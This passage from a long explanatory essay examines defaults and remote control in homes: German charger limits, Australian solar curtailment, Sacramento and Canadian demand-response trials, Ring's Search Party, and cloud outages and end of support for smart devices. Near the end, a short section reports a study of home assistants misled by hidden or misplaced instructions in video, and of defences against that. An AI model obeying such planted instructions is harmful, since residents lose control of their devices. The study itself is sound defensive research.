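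In Germany, the cables in a street can overload if many cars charge at once, even when the country has plenty of electricity. The German energy agency, dena (2024), argues that Germany cannot delay installing heat pumps and chargers until the low-voltage network has been expanded, because it needs them to meet its climate targets. Remote limits let households connect new devices without waiting for the expansion.

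The network operator sends a command to the company that runs the electricity meter, which passes it to the household's equipment. According to the software company envelio, the owner must make sure that the device carries out the command immediately. When the operator controls a device directly, it must normally leave it at least 4.2 kW of power, although a different minimum applies to large heat pumps. The law rules out a complete switch-off, according to the supplier Ohra Energie.

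For a car, that minimum is fairly generous. A driver who needs 21 kWh would wait five hours at 4.2 kW instead of about two with a common 11 kW charger, but a car plugged in at ten in the evening would still be ready by morning. A limit on a heat pump could matter more during a long cold spell. In comments written for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, the consultancy Consentec (2022) objected that the main proposal in the regulator's 2022 draft set no limit on the hours of control per day.

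In return, owners pay lower network charges. They automatically get a fixed annual reduction, but can choose a lower price per unit instead if the device has its own meter. Those who keep the fixed reduction can also choose charges that vary by time of day if they have a smart meter. Whichever option they choose, owners can't stop the company from limiting the device.

Devices connected before 2024 without an earlier control agreement are permanently exempt from the new system, though their owners may join voluntarily, according to Stadtwerke Bamberg (2024), a municipal utility in Bavaria. Devices with such an agreement keep their old terms until the end of 2028 and then move to the new system. Night storage heaters don't have to take part, and owners of equipment that isn't on the regulator's list cannot join to get lower charges, according to Stadtwerke Bamberg (2025).

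A resident may well have more practical control under Germany's compulsory system than in a voluntary programme with lockouts. Xcel customers can decline to join, but those who do join may be unable to change the temperature during an emergency. Owners of chargers in Germany have to accept the limit, but they know in advance how much electricity they will still be able to use.

### Solar panels in Australia

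In Australia, remote curtailment mainly affects the electricity that homes produce. On mild, sunny days, rooftop solar panels can generate so much power that the grid is hard to keep stable. Since September 2020, South Australia has required that new rooftop systems can be disconnected remotely. The authorities first used remote disconnection to protect the grid in March 2021. Victoria introduced a similar requirement for new small systems in October 2024.

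When an electricity company switches off a home's solar panels, the household can still draw electricity from the grid, so nobody is left in the heat or the dark. This makes curtailment easier to justify on health grounds than a thermostat lockout, even though owners who install new panels cannot opt out. However, owners may lose payments for exported power and have to buy electricity that the panels would have supplied. Whether that cost is fair depends on how often curtailment happens and whether the same households bear the cost each time.

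### Switching a British meter to prepayment

British energy suppliers can remotely switch a smart meter from credit, where the customer pays after using the energy, to prepayment. They do this to recover debts or prevent new ones, not to relieve the grid. The heating still works after the switch, but the customer has to keep topping up the meter. The supply can stop once the prepaid balance and any emergency allowance run out, so a household that cannot afford to top up may lose its supply without the supplier ordering a disconnection.

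The older way to move a customer to prepayment was to obtain a court warrant and fit a prepayment meter in person. In February 2023, The Times reported that contractors working for British Gas had forced their way into vulnerable customers' homes to fit these meters. Suppliers then paused compulsory installations at the request of Ofgem, the energy regulator. In November 2023, Ofgem introduced binding rules that cover both installation under a warrant and remote switching of smart meters to prepayment.

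Before moving a customer to prepayment without consent, a supplier must try to make contact at least ten times and carry out a welfare visit. Without the visit, the supplier could make the switch remotely, and nobody from the company would have a chance to see a cot or an oxygen machine in the home. Suppliers may not impose prepayment on households that need a continuous supply for health reasons, have a child under two, or include someone aged 75 or over who has no other support at home.

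## Should automation be on unless the resident refuses?

Many customers never reply when an electricity company writes to them about a new scheme, so the default determines whether they are enrolled. Under opt-in enrolment, the company includes a household only after somebody agrees, while under opt-out enrolment it includes the household unless somebody refuses.

A second default applies once a household has joined. Each time the grid is short of power, the system can either act unless a resident stops it or wait until a resident acts. Xcel's customers in Colorado had to opt in to AC Rewards, but after that their thermostats changed automatically. Economists have tested the first default, whether households join automatically, in Sacramento and the second in Canada. Amazon uses both in Search Party, a feature of its Ring cameras that looks for lost dogs.

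| | A resident must act each time | The system acts unless a resident stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in enrolment | Sacramento's tariff by invitation | AC Rewards, Canada's automatic programme |
| Opt-out enrolment | Sacramento's tariff by default | Search Party's scans |

### A tariff in Sacramento

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District, which supplies about 530,000 homes in California, compared the two kinds of enrolment between 2011 and 2013. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) analyses the results. The utility invited one randomly chosen set of households to join a new tariff and told another set that it would enrol them unless they objected. A control group stayed on the standard tariff and heard nothing about the new ones.

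The trial included two new tariffs. One charged 75 cents per kWh between 4 and 7 pm on 12 critical days each summer, with at least a day's notice. The other charged 27 cents in the same hours on every working weekday. At all other times both cost slightly less than the standard tariff, which charged about 9 cents for the first 700 kWh a month and 18 cents after that. The utility did not control any appliances, so households that wanted to use less at the peak had to turn down the air conditioning themselves.

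About 20% of the invited households joined, after two mailings, cards on their front doors and a two-month telephone campaign. The opt-out households got one mailing and a reminder postcard. More than 95% were enrolled when the new prices began, and about 90% were still enrolled at the end of the second summer, excluding those who had moved. The utility had expected only half to stay.

More than 70% of households were passive, meaning that they would stay if the utility enrolled them but would not join if asked. By comparing the opt-in and opt-out groups, Fowlie and colleagues estimated that passive households cut their peak use by about half as much, on average, as those that actively joined. Suppose that 20 of every 100 households are active and 70 are passive, and that each active household cuts one unit. Opt-in enrollment would then save 20 units, and opt-out enrollment about 55.

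| Response per 100 households offered the tariff | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 active households, at 1 unit each | 20 | 20 |
| From 70 passive households, at half a unit each | 0 | 35 |
| Total | 20 | 55 |

On the critical days, passive households cut their use by 0.242 kWh an hour and active ones by 0.658. Averaged over every household that received an offer, the cut was 0.305 kWh an hour with opt-out enrolment and 0.129 with opt-in. The measured ratio was therefore about 2.4, a little smaller than the 2.75 calculated from the rounded shares.

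In the second summer, the active households' response weakened and the passive households' response grew. Some of that growth may have come from households whose bills had jumped by at least 20% in the first year. These households made larger cuts in the second year, and Fowlie and colleagues suggest that the high bills caught their attention.

They also estimated each plan's net benefit to the utility if it ran for ten years across all its customers. With opt-out enrolment, the critical-peak tariff would bring over $55 million, or roughly $10 per home per year, and the weekday tariff over $23 million. With opt-in enrolment, the weekday tariff would cost more than it saved.

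### Why so few people switched

To find out why people stayed with the default, Fowlie and colleagues calculated what each household would gain or lose on the new tariffs without changing how it used electricity. They applied each tariff to hourly meter readings from the summer before the trial. They found that 51% of households would have saved money on the critical-peak tariff and 34% on the weekday tariff.

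Expected savings had almost no relation to who took part, which suggests that people had not weighed up the offer. Of the few households that opted out of the weekday tariff, 60% gave up a plan that would have cut their bills.

The effort of switching does not easily explain this pattern. Leaving took only a phone call, a text or an email, and that effort would have to be implausibly great to keep so many people from switching. Even then, the households with the most at stake should have switched more often. Procrastination does not fit well either. The invited households had to join by 1 June 2012 and received frequent reminders, so those with the most to gain should have acted before the deadline, but the link between savings and joining was still tiny. Procrastination also would not make anyone leave a tariff that saved them money.

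Fowlie and colleagues therefore favour inattention as the explanation. To know whether the tariff suited it, a household would have had to study its hourly electricity use. For the critical-peak plan, they estimate that an informed choice was worth $3 to $14 over two years to the average household if it did not change its habits, and at most $24 to $31. Many people could sensibly decide that this was not worth an evening's work. Some may also have taken the default as advice from a utility they trusted. The two explanations cannot be separated using the trial's data, and a company with a worse reputation might lose more customers from its default plan.

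Inattention is less worrying for residents' welfare than high switching costs would have been. People stayed because little was at stake, and anyone who came to dislike the tariff could leave by phone. Almost 90% of those who answered a survey at the end were satisfied with their new tariff, compared with 80% in the control group. However, only 26% of the opt-out participants answered, and people who ignore letters about their tariff may well ignore surveys too.

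The same result means that the default enrolled households that would lose money as readily as those that would save. About 5.6% of households stood to lose more than $50 on the critical-peak tariff over the life of the programme if they changed nothing. Across the utility's 530,000 homes, that would be nearly 30,000 households. Some would avoid the loss by using less in the late afternoon, but no one can tell from a lower bill how hot the house became. The trial left out customers on medical assistance programmes, for whom that heat might matter most.

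The Sacramento utility had the data to predict which households were likely to save. A household's gain or loss in the summer before the trial correlated with its result the next summer, at 0.73 for the critical-peak tariff and 0.82 for the weekday one. A company could therefore enrol the likely savers by default and invite the rest, or at least print each household's own estimate in the letter. Enrolling only the likely savers by default would cost it money, since the Sacramento utility had set its prices to break even with a random mix of customers. A company could also promise that nobody will pay more than before, as a smaller experiment in Los Alamos did, although that removes part of the reason to cut back.

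### Automatic cuts in Canada

In Sacramento, the default changed which price people paid. In *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a default that operates appliances. They worked with a large Canadian electricity company and about 1,000 households from February 2022 to June 2023.

About 600 of these households took part in peak events, three-hour periods on weekday mornings or evenings when the company paid them to use less electricity. Each household had its own random schedule of about three or four events a month, so the researchers could compare its use during an event with its use at other times and with that of other households that had no event at that hour. An app notified households 21 hours and two hours before each event. Most events paid between 1 and 3 Canadian dollars for cuts of 10% to 50%, and some paid up to 6.

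One group had to make its cuts by hand. In a second group, electricians fitted controllers to electric heaters, water heaters or car chargers so residents could turn the devices down from a phone. The third group had the same equipment, but the company turned the devices down itself unless a resident pressed a button in the app.

| Group | Who cuts the power | Average cut during events |
|---|---|---|
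| Automatic | The company, unless a resident overrides it | 26.3% |
| App control | The resident, by phone | 4.8% |
| Manual | The resident, by hand | 5.3% |

The homes with automatic cuts and those with app control had the same devices, information and rewards, so the default is the most likely reason for the gap between them. Remote control alone gave no detectable advantage over walking to the thermostat. Higher rewards made no measurable difference in any group. On event days when nobody opened the app, households in the automatic group still used about 22% less electricity, while those in the other two groups used about 2% less.

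Residents cancelled only 4% of the automatic cuts, counting each device in each event separately. About 90% of those cancellations involved thermostats. People can feel a colder room within the hour, whereas a water heater can often stay off for an evening without anyone noticing. This suggests that residents cancelled cuts when they had a reason to.

The low override rate is also relevant to the dispute over AC Rewards, where customers who knew about an event were more likely to opt out. The Canadian company announced every event twice and still kept nearly all of the cuts. That weakens the case for not announcing events, and for lockouts, though three hours of reduced heating in Canada may be easier to bear than reduced air conditioning on a hot afternoon in Denver.

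Everyone in the Canadian experiment was a homeowner who had already downloaded the company's app and agreed to take part. Of those invited to the automatic programme, 42% accepted and completed the installation, compared with 48% for app control and 59% for the manual programme. If the households that declined made no cuts, the automatic programme reduced electricity use by about 11% averaged over everyone invited, compared with 2% for app control and 3% for the manual programme. A company can thus ask permission first, lose more than half of the households and still get several times the reduction that the other two programmes achieve.

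Neither experiment combined opt-out enrolment with automatic control, so multiplying their results would not reliably predict the combined effect. People who ignore a letter about prices might object to a company turning down their heating, and somebody would still have to let an electrician in to install the controls.

Electricity use jumped at the end of each event as water tanks reheated and cars resumed charging. The random schedules spread these jumps over many days, but a company that ended an event in thousands of homes at once could create a new peak. It could avoid this by staggering the endings, as the Canadian utility suggested.

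### When defaults provoke resistance

People tend to accept a default until it makes them uncomfortable. Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees*, lowered the default temperature in offices at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development during winter. On average, each degree off the default lowered the temperature that workers chose by 0.38 °C. But lowering the default by 1 °C reduced the chosen temperature more than lowering it by 2 °C, presumably because the bigger change drove more people to turn the heating up. The default had less effect on workers who had often adjusted their thermostats beforehand. An electricity company that asks for a four-degree change may therefore get a smaller change than one that asks for two degrees.

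Researchers also disagree about how well nudges work in general. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for example through a reminder or a different default, but leaves every option open. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as small to medium. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) argued in reply that journals had left out many studies in which nudges failed. Correcting for this reduced the average effect to 0.04, or almost nothing. Results varied widely, however, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does not.

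Publication bias is a reason to doubt that the next company will see the same difference, though it cannot explain away the gap between 20% and 95% enrolment in a randomised trial of thousands of homes. According to Fowlie and colleagues, invitations to tariffs of this kind usually attract only 2% to 10% of customers. In Los Alamos the figure was 64%, but those households had already volunteered for an experiment. The effect of a default depends on who gets the offer, who makes it and how hard the company recruits.

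### Sidewalk and Search Party

Amazon uses opt-out enrolment for features that largely benefit other people. Amazon Sidewalk links certain Ring cameras and Echo speakers into a wireless network that other people's devices, such as a tracker on a lost pet, can use to reach the internet. The network uses a little of each household's internet connection. According to Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now*, Amazon may enrol Ring owners automatically. Owners can disable Sidewalk in the Ring app's Control Center.

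Ring introduced Search Party in the United States in October 2025. When somebody reports a missing dog in the app, outdoor Ring cameras nearby use AI to search their recordings for it. Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party* explains that if a camera finds a likely match, the camera's owner receives a picture of the missing dog along with the footage, and can share the footage or ignore the alert. The search ends after a few hours unless the dog's owner renews it. A related feature, Fire Watch, looks for smoke and flames when a wildfire comes near.

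Search Party has different defaults for scanning and sharing. The Consumer Reports guide, written after Ring advertised the feature during the Super Bowl in February 2026, lists it as on by default. Ring doesn't ask the owner before each scan, but it does ask before sharing anything. For Fire Watch, the owner must agree to share snapshots for each fire, and sharing stops after 24 hours unless the owner extends it.

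Engadget's *Here's how to disable Ring's creepy Search Party feature* describes turning Search Party off as fairly easy. The owner opens the Control Center, selects Search Party and disables the pet and fire searches for each camera. In a letter to Ring, Krishnamoorthi (2026), a member of the US Congress, counted six steps and called the opt-out design confusing. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the steps are simple for an owner who knows the feature exists. Ring answers privacy questions by pointing out that owners can turn Search Party off at any time or exclude individual cameras.

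The Super Bowl advertisement made many more people aware of the feature, and the reaction was hostile. Krishnamoorthi objected that the feature relied on "only passive consent" from camera owners and that their neighbours knew little about it. Senator Edward Markey took the opportunity to urge Amazon to remove face recognition from its doorbells, according to Markey's office (2026). Ring soon ended a planned partnership with Flock Safety, a surveillance company that works with police, and Techdirt's *Ring's Super Bowl Ad Generates So Much Backlash* (2026) attributed the decision to the outcry.

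Owners who accept a search for dogs may later find that it covers more than dogs. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, told employees in October 2025 that Search Party was "first for finding dogs", according to 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand 'Search Party' Surveillance Beyond Dogs*. If Ring expanded the search, owners who had never changed the setting would be included unless Ring asked them again.

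The benefits of Search Party so far look modest. Amazon's chief executive said that it had found 99 dogs in 90 days, and Engadget estimated a success rate of about 0.005%, which it expected to rise with wider use. Ring has since extended the feature to Britain. *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates* (Wilmot, 2026) announced an October launch there involving "participating" camera owners. Ring's help page for the two countries explains how to turn Search Party on or off but does not state whether new cameras have it on by default.

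A search of this kind does need many cameras, which is the best reason for switching it on everywhere. How many depends on how far the dog walks. If each camera has the same independent chance s of taking part, and the dog passes n cameras, the probability that at least one of them is searching is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

| Share of cameras taking part | Dog passes 1 camera | 5 cameras | 10 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
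| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 95% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The 20% and 95% are Sacramento's rates for a tariff, and camera owners may behave differently. Still, on a street with plenty of cameras, inviting owners to opt in would preserve most of the benefit if one in five accepted. If only one in 20 did, Ring would have to persuade more people to achieve that.

Defaults can protect residents as well. Ring owners who wanted end-to-end encryption, which prevents even Ring from viewing their videos, had to turn it on themselves and lose features such as shared accounts and person detection. In August 2026 Ring announced stronger encryption as the default, so owners who never open the settings will get it too. Footage still goes to the company's servers, but Ring will delete it after using it to run smart features (Bonk, 2026, *Ring introduces better default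 encryption standards to address privacy concerns*). Fight for the Future, the campaign group behind *Ring = ICE*, wants people to switch the cameras off altogether, but it called the change "a big security improvement" because Ring will keep the key for only 24 hours.

Companies do not always agree to such changes. In 2022 Amazon refused to stop Ring devices from recording sound by default, according to a letter from Markey (2025).

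### Opt-out, opt-in or a required answer

Supporters of opt-out enrolment can fairly reply that the old arrangement is a default too. Few customers in Sacramento had chosen the standard tariff, and about half would have paid less on the critical-peak tariff without changing their habits. If the utility had relied on invitations, most of those people would have kept paying more, and the grid would have lost the reduction in their electricity use on the hottest afternoons.

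Opponents answer that staying in a scheme is not the same as agreeing to it, and the Sacramento figures support them. About 95 of every 100 households stayed when the utility enrolled them, but only 20 joined when it asked. Nearly four-fifths of the households on the opt-out tariff would therefore not have signed up for it. Failure to join is also weak evidence of opposition, because only about five of the 80 households that did not accept an invitation would have left if the utility had enrolled them. It is therefore a mistake to read a 20% response as public opposition or 95% enrolment as public support.

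Opt-in enrolment provides better evidence of agreement than opt-out, but only for the person who opts in. Ring's face recognition feature, Familiar Faces, is off until a camera's owner turns it on. Biometric Update's *Ring faces new scrutiny as lawmaker warns of biometric surveillance crisis* reports that it then scans everyone who comes into view, whether or not they have consented. A courier has no setting to change under either default. An account holder who signs up for thermostat control also commits everyone else in the home.

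A company can instead require an answer, for example with a set-up screen that will not close until the owner picks yes or no. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied an American firm that made new employees decide whether to join its pension plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to ask to join. Many people evidently wanted the pension but had not got round to joining, and the firm found this out without deciding for them.

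Required choice works less well for electricity tariffs. A utility cannot reasonably cut off a home that fails to reply, so it still needs a default for those homes. The replies it does get may be poor guesses. In Sacramento, even the people who cared enough to leave the weekday tariff were usually wrong about their savings, and forcing everyone else to answer would not have made them better informed. The Search Party question is much easier. A camera owner needs no meter readings to decide whether Ring may search her recordings for a neighbour's dog, and Ring can ask her on the set-up screen she already sees when she installs the camera.

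How well each default works depends on what a resident could lose, how easily she can leave, whether she knows about the scheme and who gains from it. The four schemes differ widely on these points.

| | Sacramento tariff | Canadian automatic cuts | Sidewalk | Search Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a resident could lose | Money each summer, or a cool house | Warmth or hot water for a few hours | A little internet capacity | Privacy, including that of passers-by |
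| How to leave | Call, text or email | Cancel any event in the app | Change a setting | Change settings, but only the owner can |
| Notice | A mailing and a postcard | Two alerts before each event | Easy to miss | Easy to miss before the advertisement |
| Who gains | The utility and many customers | Participants and the grid | Owners of nearby devices, and Amazon | Dog owners, and Ring |
| What staying in shows | Little | Some agreement, after an explicit yes | Very little | Little from owners, nothing from passers-by |

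Opt-out enrolment is easiest to defend for the Sacramento tariff, because the average stakes were low, leaving was simple, and many who stayed gained. A minority stood to lose $50 or more, which is a reason to add a bill guarantee or a personal estimate. Customers with medical needs should stay out unless they ask to join. The argument would fail if the company made leaving slow or expensive, because some customers would then stay despite objecting.

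For remote control of appliances, the evidence better supports Canada's combination of opt-in enrolment and automatic action. Residents agreed to the equipment once and then did not have to think about it several times a month. A programme with lockouts needs even clearer consent at the start, because residents cannot correct the decision later. But for a water heater, there is little reason to require new consent for every event, and the experiment suggests that doing so would lose most of the benefit.

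Sidewalk is a closer case. The burden on each household is slight, but the household gets little in return unless it owns a compatible device, and a person who doesn't know that the network exists isn't sharing her connection willingly. Asking her at set-up would take a few seconds. Fewer households would probably join Amazon's network, though, which would make it less useful to people who rely on it to find things.

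The case for opt-out enrolment is weakest for Ring's Search Party, because much of the burden falls on people who cannot opt out. Asking owners first would not obtain their neighbours' consent either, but fewer cameras would search the street, and the owner of each one would know it was being used. If Ring later wanted to search for something other than dogs and fires, it should not assume that owners' earlier consent covers the new search.

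## What happens when the supplier or the connection fails?

The right to override a device is of little use if the only override button is in an app that has stopped working. Many smart home devices depend on computers run by companies elsewhere, so a resident can lose control because of a remote fault, a business decision, or a login in somebody else's name. How much control she keeps depends on the device's fallback, meaning how it works when its software, supplier or connection fails.

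### The route of a command

Suppose a resident asks an Echo speaker to turn on a lamp. Amazon's servers convert her speech into a standard instruction. As Amazon's *Tutorial* explains, Alexa sends this instruction to software from the lamp's maker, which contacts the lamp through the cloud and reports whether the command worked. The request crosses the internet several times, even though the lamp is in the same room as the speaker. A command from the maker's own phone app bypasses Amazon but often still goes through the maker's servers.

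An ordinary wall switch works without the supplier or an internet connection. Amazon says a device can notify Alexa after somebody turns on a light by hand, so losing the internet only leaves the app out of date. But some switches are really wireless buttons that send a message to a hub, and they stop working when the hub fails.

| Point of failure | What the resident loses | What may still work |
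|---|---|---|
| Home internet connection | Voice commands and control from outside | Wall switches, and apps that reach the device directly |
| Assistant company's servers | Voice commands | The maker's app |
| Account or login | The app, voice commands and many settings | Buttons on the device |
| Maker's servers | The maker's app, and assistants that go through it | Buttons, and schedules stored on the device |
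| Home Wi-Fi or hub | All control from a phone or speaker | Buttons and wall switches |
| Report back to the app | Reliable information about the device | Going to look |

The last row matters most for old devices. *RASC* (2026), a paper on software for smart buildings, explains that some of these devices cannot report their state, so the cloud service treats its last command as successful. The app may then show a lamp as off when it is on.

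Each extra service on the route also makes a command less reliable. If a command needs n services that fail independently, and each works a fraction a of the time, the command works a fraction aⁿ of the time. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If a command needs four such services, the resident loses control for about 35 hours a year.

Real services often fail together, because many companies rent computers from the same few suppliers. When failures overlap, the total hours of failure fall, but backups become less useful. The owners Zaidi and colleagues surveyed turned to a maker's app when their hub stopped working. The app would not help if the hub had stopped because of a failure at a data centre they both depended on.

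Many devices depend on the cloud even when they have little need for it. *Is Your Kettle Smarter Than a Hacker?* (2024) reports that 21 of 41 devices tested lacked local connectivity, contrary to a European security guideline that devices should keep working if the cloud fails. The test covered only the link between device and app, so some of the 21 may still have had usable buttons. *Network Service Dependencies in Commodity Internet-of-Things Devices* (2019) found that a Hive thermostat did not work properly without a network connection, although it seemed to need only information from inside the home.

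### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a fault at its data centres in northern Virginia cut off services around the world. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the software that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other services rely. One copy of the software was running late and replaced the current list of addresses with an old one. A second copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that list. This left DynamoDB with no address, and the software could not repair the problem itself.

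Engineers restored the addresses by hand in a little over two and a half hours, but the failure had already spread to other AWS services. The whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours.

Some Eight Sleep customers could not adjust their beds for part of that night. The company makes the Pod, a mattress cover costing nearly $2,000 that heats and cools each side of the bed. BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) quotes one user who could not change the morning alarm. Another wrote that their girlfriend's side had set itself to 110 °F (43 °C) and would not turn down. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that some people were stuck in a sitting position and one woman had to unplug her bed.

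These reports come from customers and differ somewhat on what the beds did. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243* describes Pods that reportedly stayed at their previous settings. Keeping the last setting would be a reasonable fallback for a thermostat set to 68 °F, but it is a poor one for a heated bed, particularly if the person in it cannot easily get up and reach the plug.

The day after the outage, Eight Sleep began sending out an "outage mode" that lets users turn the Pod on or off, change its temperature and flatten the base from their phones over Bluetooth, without the company's servers. Since the company could add this so quickly, the beds apparently already had the hardware for it. BNN Bloomberg mentions a report of an earlier outage that June, so the company had some warning.

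The same AWS failure affected products that people use for security. Users reported that Ring cameras and Alexa speakers had stopped working, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025).

Large outages continued in 2026. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare as well as AWS. On 17 August, Google Home users had trouble that lasted into the next day. *Google Home devices should now be up and running again* (Schenck, 2026) reported that affected devices did not respond to voice commands and gave no error message. A resident who tries to turn on the heating by voice from bed may therefore not discover the failure until the room is cold.

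### When the maker ends support

Google gave owners notice before it removed early Nest thermostats from its apps on 25 October 2025. The change affected the first two generations, launched in 2011 and 2012, and a European version from 2014. Owners could no longer check or adjust their heating by phone or voice assistant.

The thermostat on the wall kept working, and owners could still use it to change the temperature and edit schedules, according to Which?'s *Google withdrawing support for older Nest thermostats*. Google told customers by email that existing schedules should continue uninterrupted, according to a copy one customer posted in the forum thread *Google Ending support for Gen 1&2 Nest Thermostats*.

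Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)* states that Nest's smoke and carbon monoxide alarms can no longer trigger an emergency shut-off through these thermostats. A resident who tried the dial and felt the radiators warm up would have no reason to suspect that a safety feature had gone.

The thermostats also stopped receiving security updates, though they continue to send diagnostic logs. Google offered eligible owners in the United States and Canada a new model at nearly half price, $149.99 or CA$219.99. Android Authority's *PSA* (2025) described a Reddit user who was building a server to restore remote control of the old ones. Owners who didn't run such a server themselves would rely on one volunteer instead of Google.

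Other products have had much worse fallbacks. The American company Insteon shut down its smart home servers without warning in April 2022, though customers could still use its wall switches by hand. When Gigaset closed its servers two years later, its smart home devices stopped working entirely, according to *A Giga-Sunset For Gigaset IoT Devices* (Voronova, 2024).

Buyers can rarely find out in advance how long a maker will support a device. In September and October 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked up 184 connected products in 64 categories, from thermostats and door locks to hearing aids. The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) reports that 163 of the product pages (88.6%) did not disclose how long support would last. Some of the other 21 used vague phrases such as "continuous software updates".

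The staff then searched Google for each product and found information for 43 of those whose pages had none. For 120 products, about 65%, neither source had an answer. One device's page promised "lifetime" support, but the maker's support page showed that security updates had stopped in 2021.

The FTC staff drew the products mainly from lists of recommended devices, so the percentages may not hold for the whole market. They also limited each search to three minutes and did not open manuals or warranties linked from the product pages, so a determined buyer might find more information. But somebody choosing between two door locks in a shop will probably spend less than three minutes looking.

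### An account in somebody else's name

A device can work perfectly and still deny a resident access. Aaron Barden, an engineer in Minnesota, came home in the autumn of 2019 to a house at 25 °C because the previous owner had left a heating schedule in the Honeywell thermostat. Barden tried to set up remote access, but the thermostat was still registered to that owner's account, according to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted.

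He eventually worked out how to cancel the schedule and set the temperature on the thermostat itself. Honeywell's customer service had a form for releasing the device from the old account, but by then he no longer needed it.

Another buyer in the article, Basinger, had less success with a home system from the American company Vivint. The previous owner gave him a guest login and remained the administrator. Basinger could control most of the house but couldn't change where the system's devices were. He realised the previous owner could still log in, change the temperature and see who came and went. To get full control, he would have had to install a new system, because Vivint was going to phase out the old one.

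Vivint told the newspaper that a transfer is easy if the former owner authorises it and the new owner has the right documents. A company has good reason to require this, because otherwise a burglar could claim the account for a house's locks and cameras. But the rule leaves a buyer dependent on someone who may have moved abroad or died. Barden avoided the problem because his thermostat had a complete set of controls on the wall.

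### Commands that nobody in the home gave

A home assistant can make ordinary mistakes, but it can also follow instructions that did not come from a resident. It takes in speech, text and images from its surroundings, and hidden or misplaced instructions in this material can mislead it. The resident then no longer controls what is sent over the connection, even though the connection still works.

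In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on 17 short videos they had acted out. In 14 videos, the right response was to do nothing or ask the resident, while the other three, which included a fall, called for action. Depending on the set-up, AI models that could interpret video wrongly acted in between zero and four of the first 14. But no model working alone acted in any of the three that called for it, and combinations of models also missed the fall.

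Zhang and colleagues estimate that simple detectors, which respond to a keyword or a body position, would have had the opposite problem and acted in all 17 cases. They therefore suggest using a physical sensor to detect a possible fall and an AI model to filter out false alarms. They did not build such a system, and 17 videos are too few to estimate how it would perform. A single accuracy score is a bad guide to safety here, because a program that never acted would have been right in 82% of the cases.

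### What each remedy costs

No single remedy deals with all of these failures.

| Remedy | Cloud outage | End of support | Lost account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published support period | No help | Advance warning | No help |
| Right to device data | No help | Easier to move to another product | Help only if the resident can prove her right |
| Open standard | Partial help | Another maker's controller may work | Possible help after a reset |
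| Local processing | Device keeps working | Device keeps working, without updates | Help only if the login is local too |
| Physical controls | Help for anyone who can reach them | Same | Same |

Publishing a support period costs a maker very little, although honouring it means paying engineers until the date arrives. The published date lets buyers compare prices properly. A $250 device with five years of support costs $50 a year if it is useless afterwards. Buyers can't tell from the date alone whether it will be useless, so the maker should also describe what will still work when support ends. A promise of support is also worth little if the company goes bankrupt.

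The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products obtain the data that their use generates, or have the company pass it to another firm. Users don't pay for access, but the firm receiving the data may have to. A household could take years of heating records to a new supplier this way. However, the Act does not oblige a company to keep its servers running, so access to their data would not have helped people cool their beds during the AWS outage.

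Open standards let products from different makers work together. Amazon describes how an Echo speaker can use Matter, the main standard for smart homes, to send a command straight to a kitchen fan without the fan's maker relaying it. Amazon's servers still interpret the spoken request, so voice control stops working if those servers fail. Households may also have to replace older devices that don't support Matter.

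With local processing, a smart home's controls run inside the home. *Sovereign* (2020), a proposal for such a system, notes that smart home logic needs little computing power, although tasks such as face recognition may need more. Fingas's *How to keep your smart home running* (2026) reports that some products already work without the internet through their own hubs. The household has to buy and maintain the hub, and the system needs strong protection against intruders within range of the home network.

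Google offers device makers a local route in addition to the cloud. Google's *Enable local fulfillment for Cloud-to-cloud integrations* explains that this route sends commands directly to a Google Home device in the house. But Google's *Ways to build* says the route isn't available for devices that need a second identity check, such as a PIN. This probably rules out many door locks, which are among the worst devices to lose in an outage.

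Residents with technical skills can run their smart homes themselves with Home Assistant, an open-source control system. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, warn that setting it up and maintaining it takes so much expertise that other users may give up. They tested whether language models could take over some of this work, including recovery from cloud outages, with promising results. However, their computer could not run the larger open models, so they used models hosted online. A repair assistant that depended on hosted models would be unavailable when the home's internet connection failed.

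The video model that Zhang and colleagues tested needs about 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, too much to run continuously in a home. A sensible compromise is to process simple commands in the home and send harder requests to the cloud. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) proposes running low-risk actions, such as controlling the lights, in the home.

Physical controls are the only remedy that works without a network, an account or a company. They add some cost to each device and can't help someone who is away from home. They are also much less useful if the maker leaves out functions, as Eight Sleep's customers found. Laws can prevent such omissions for particular products, as Britain's rules on car chargers do.

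Rachel is the disabled woman who wanted automation so that she could rely less on carers. If she controlled her lights and heating by voice through the cloud, an outage would make her wait for a carer again, and a dial on the wall would not help her. She would need speech recognition that runs in the home, which *Towards Energy-Efficient and Low-Latency Voice-Controlled Smart Homes* (2025) proposes partly because of outages.

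## How do city systems choose for people who cannot opt out?

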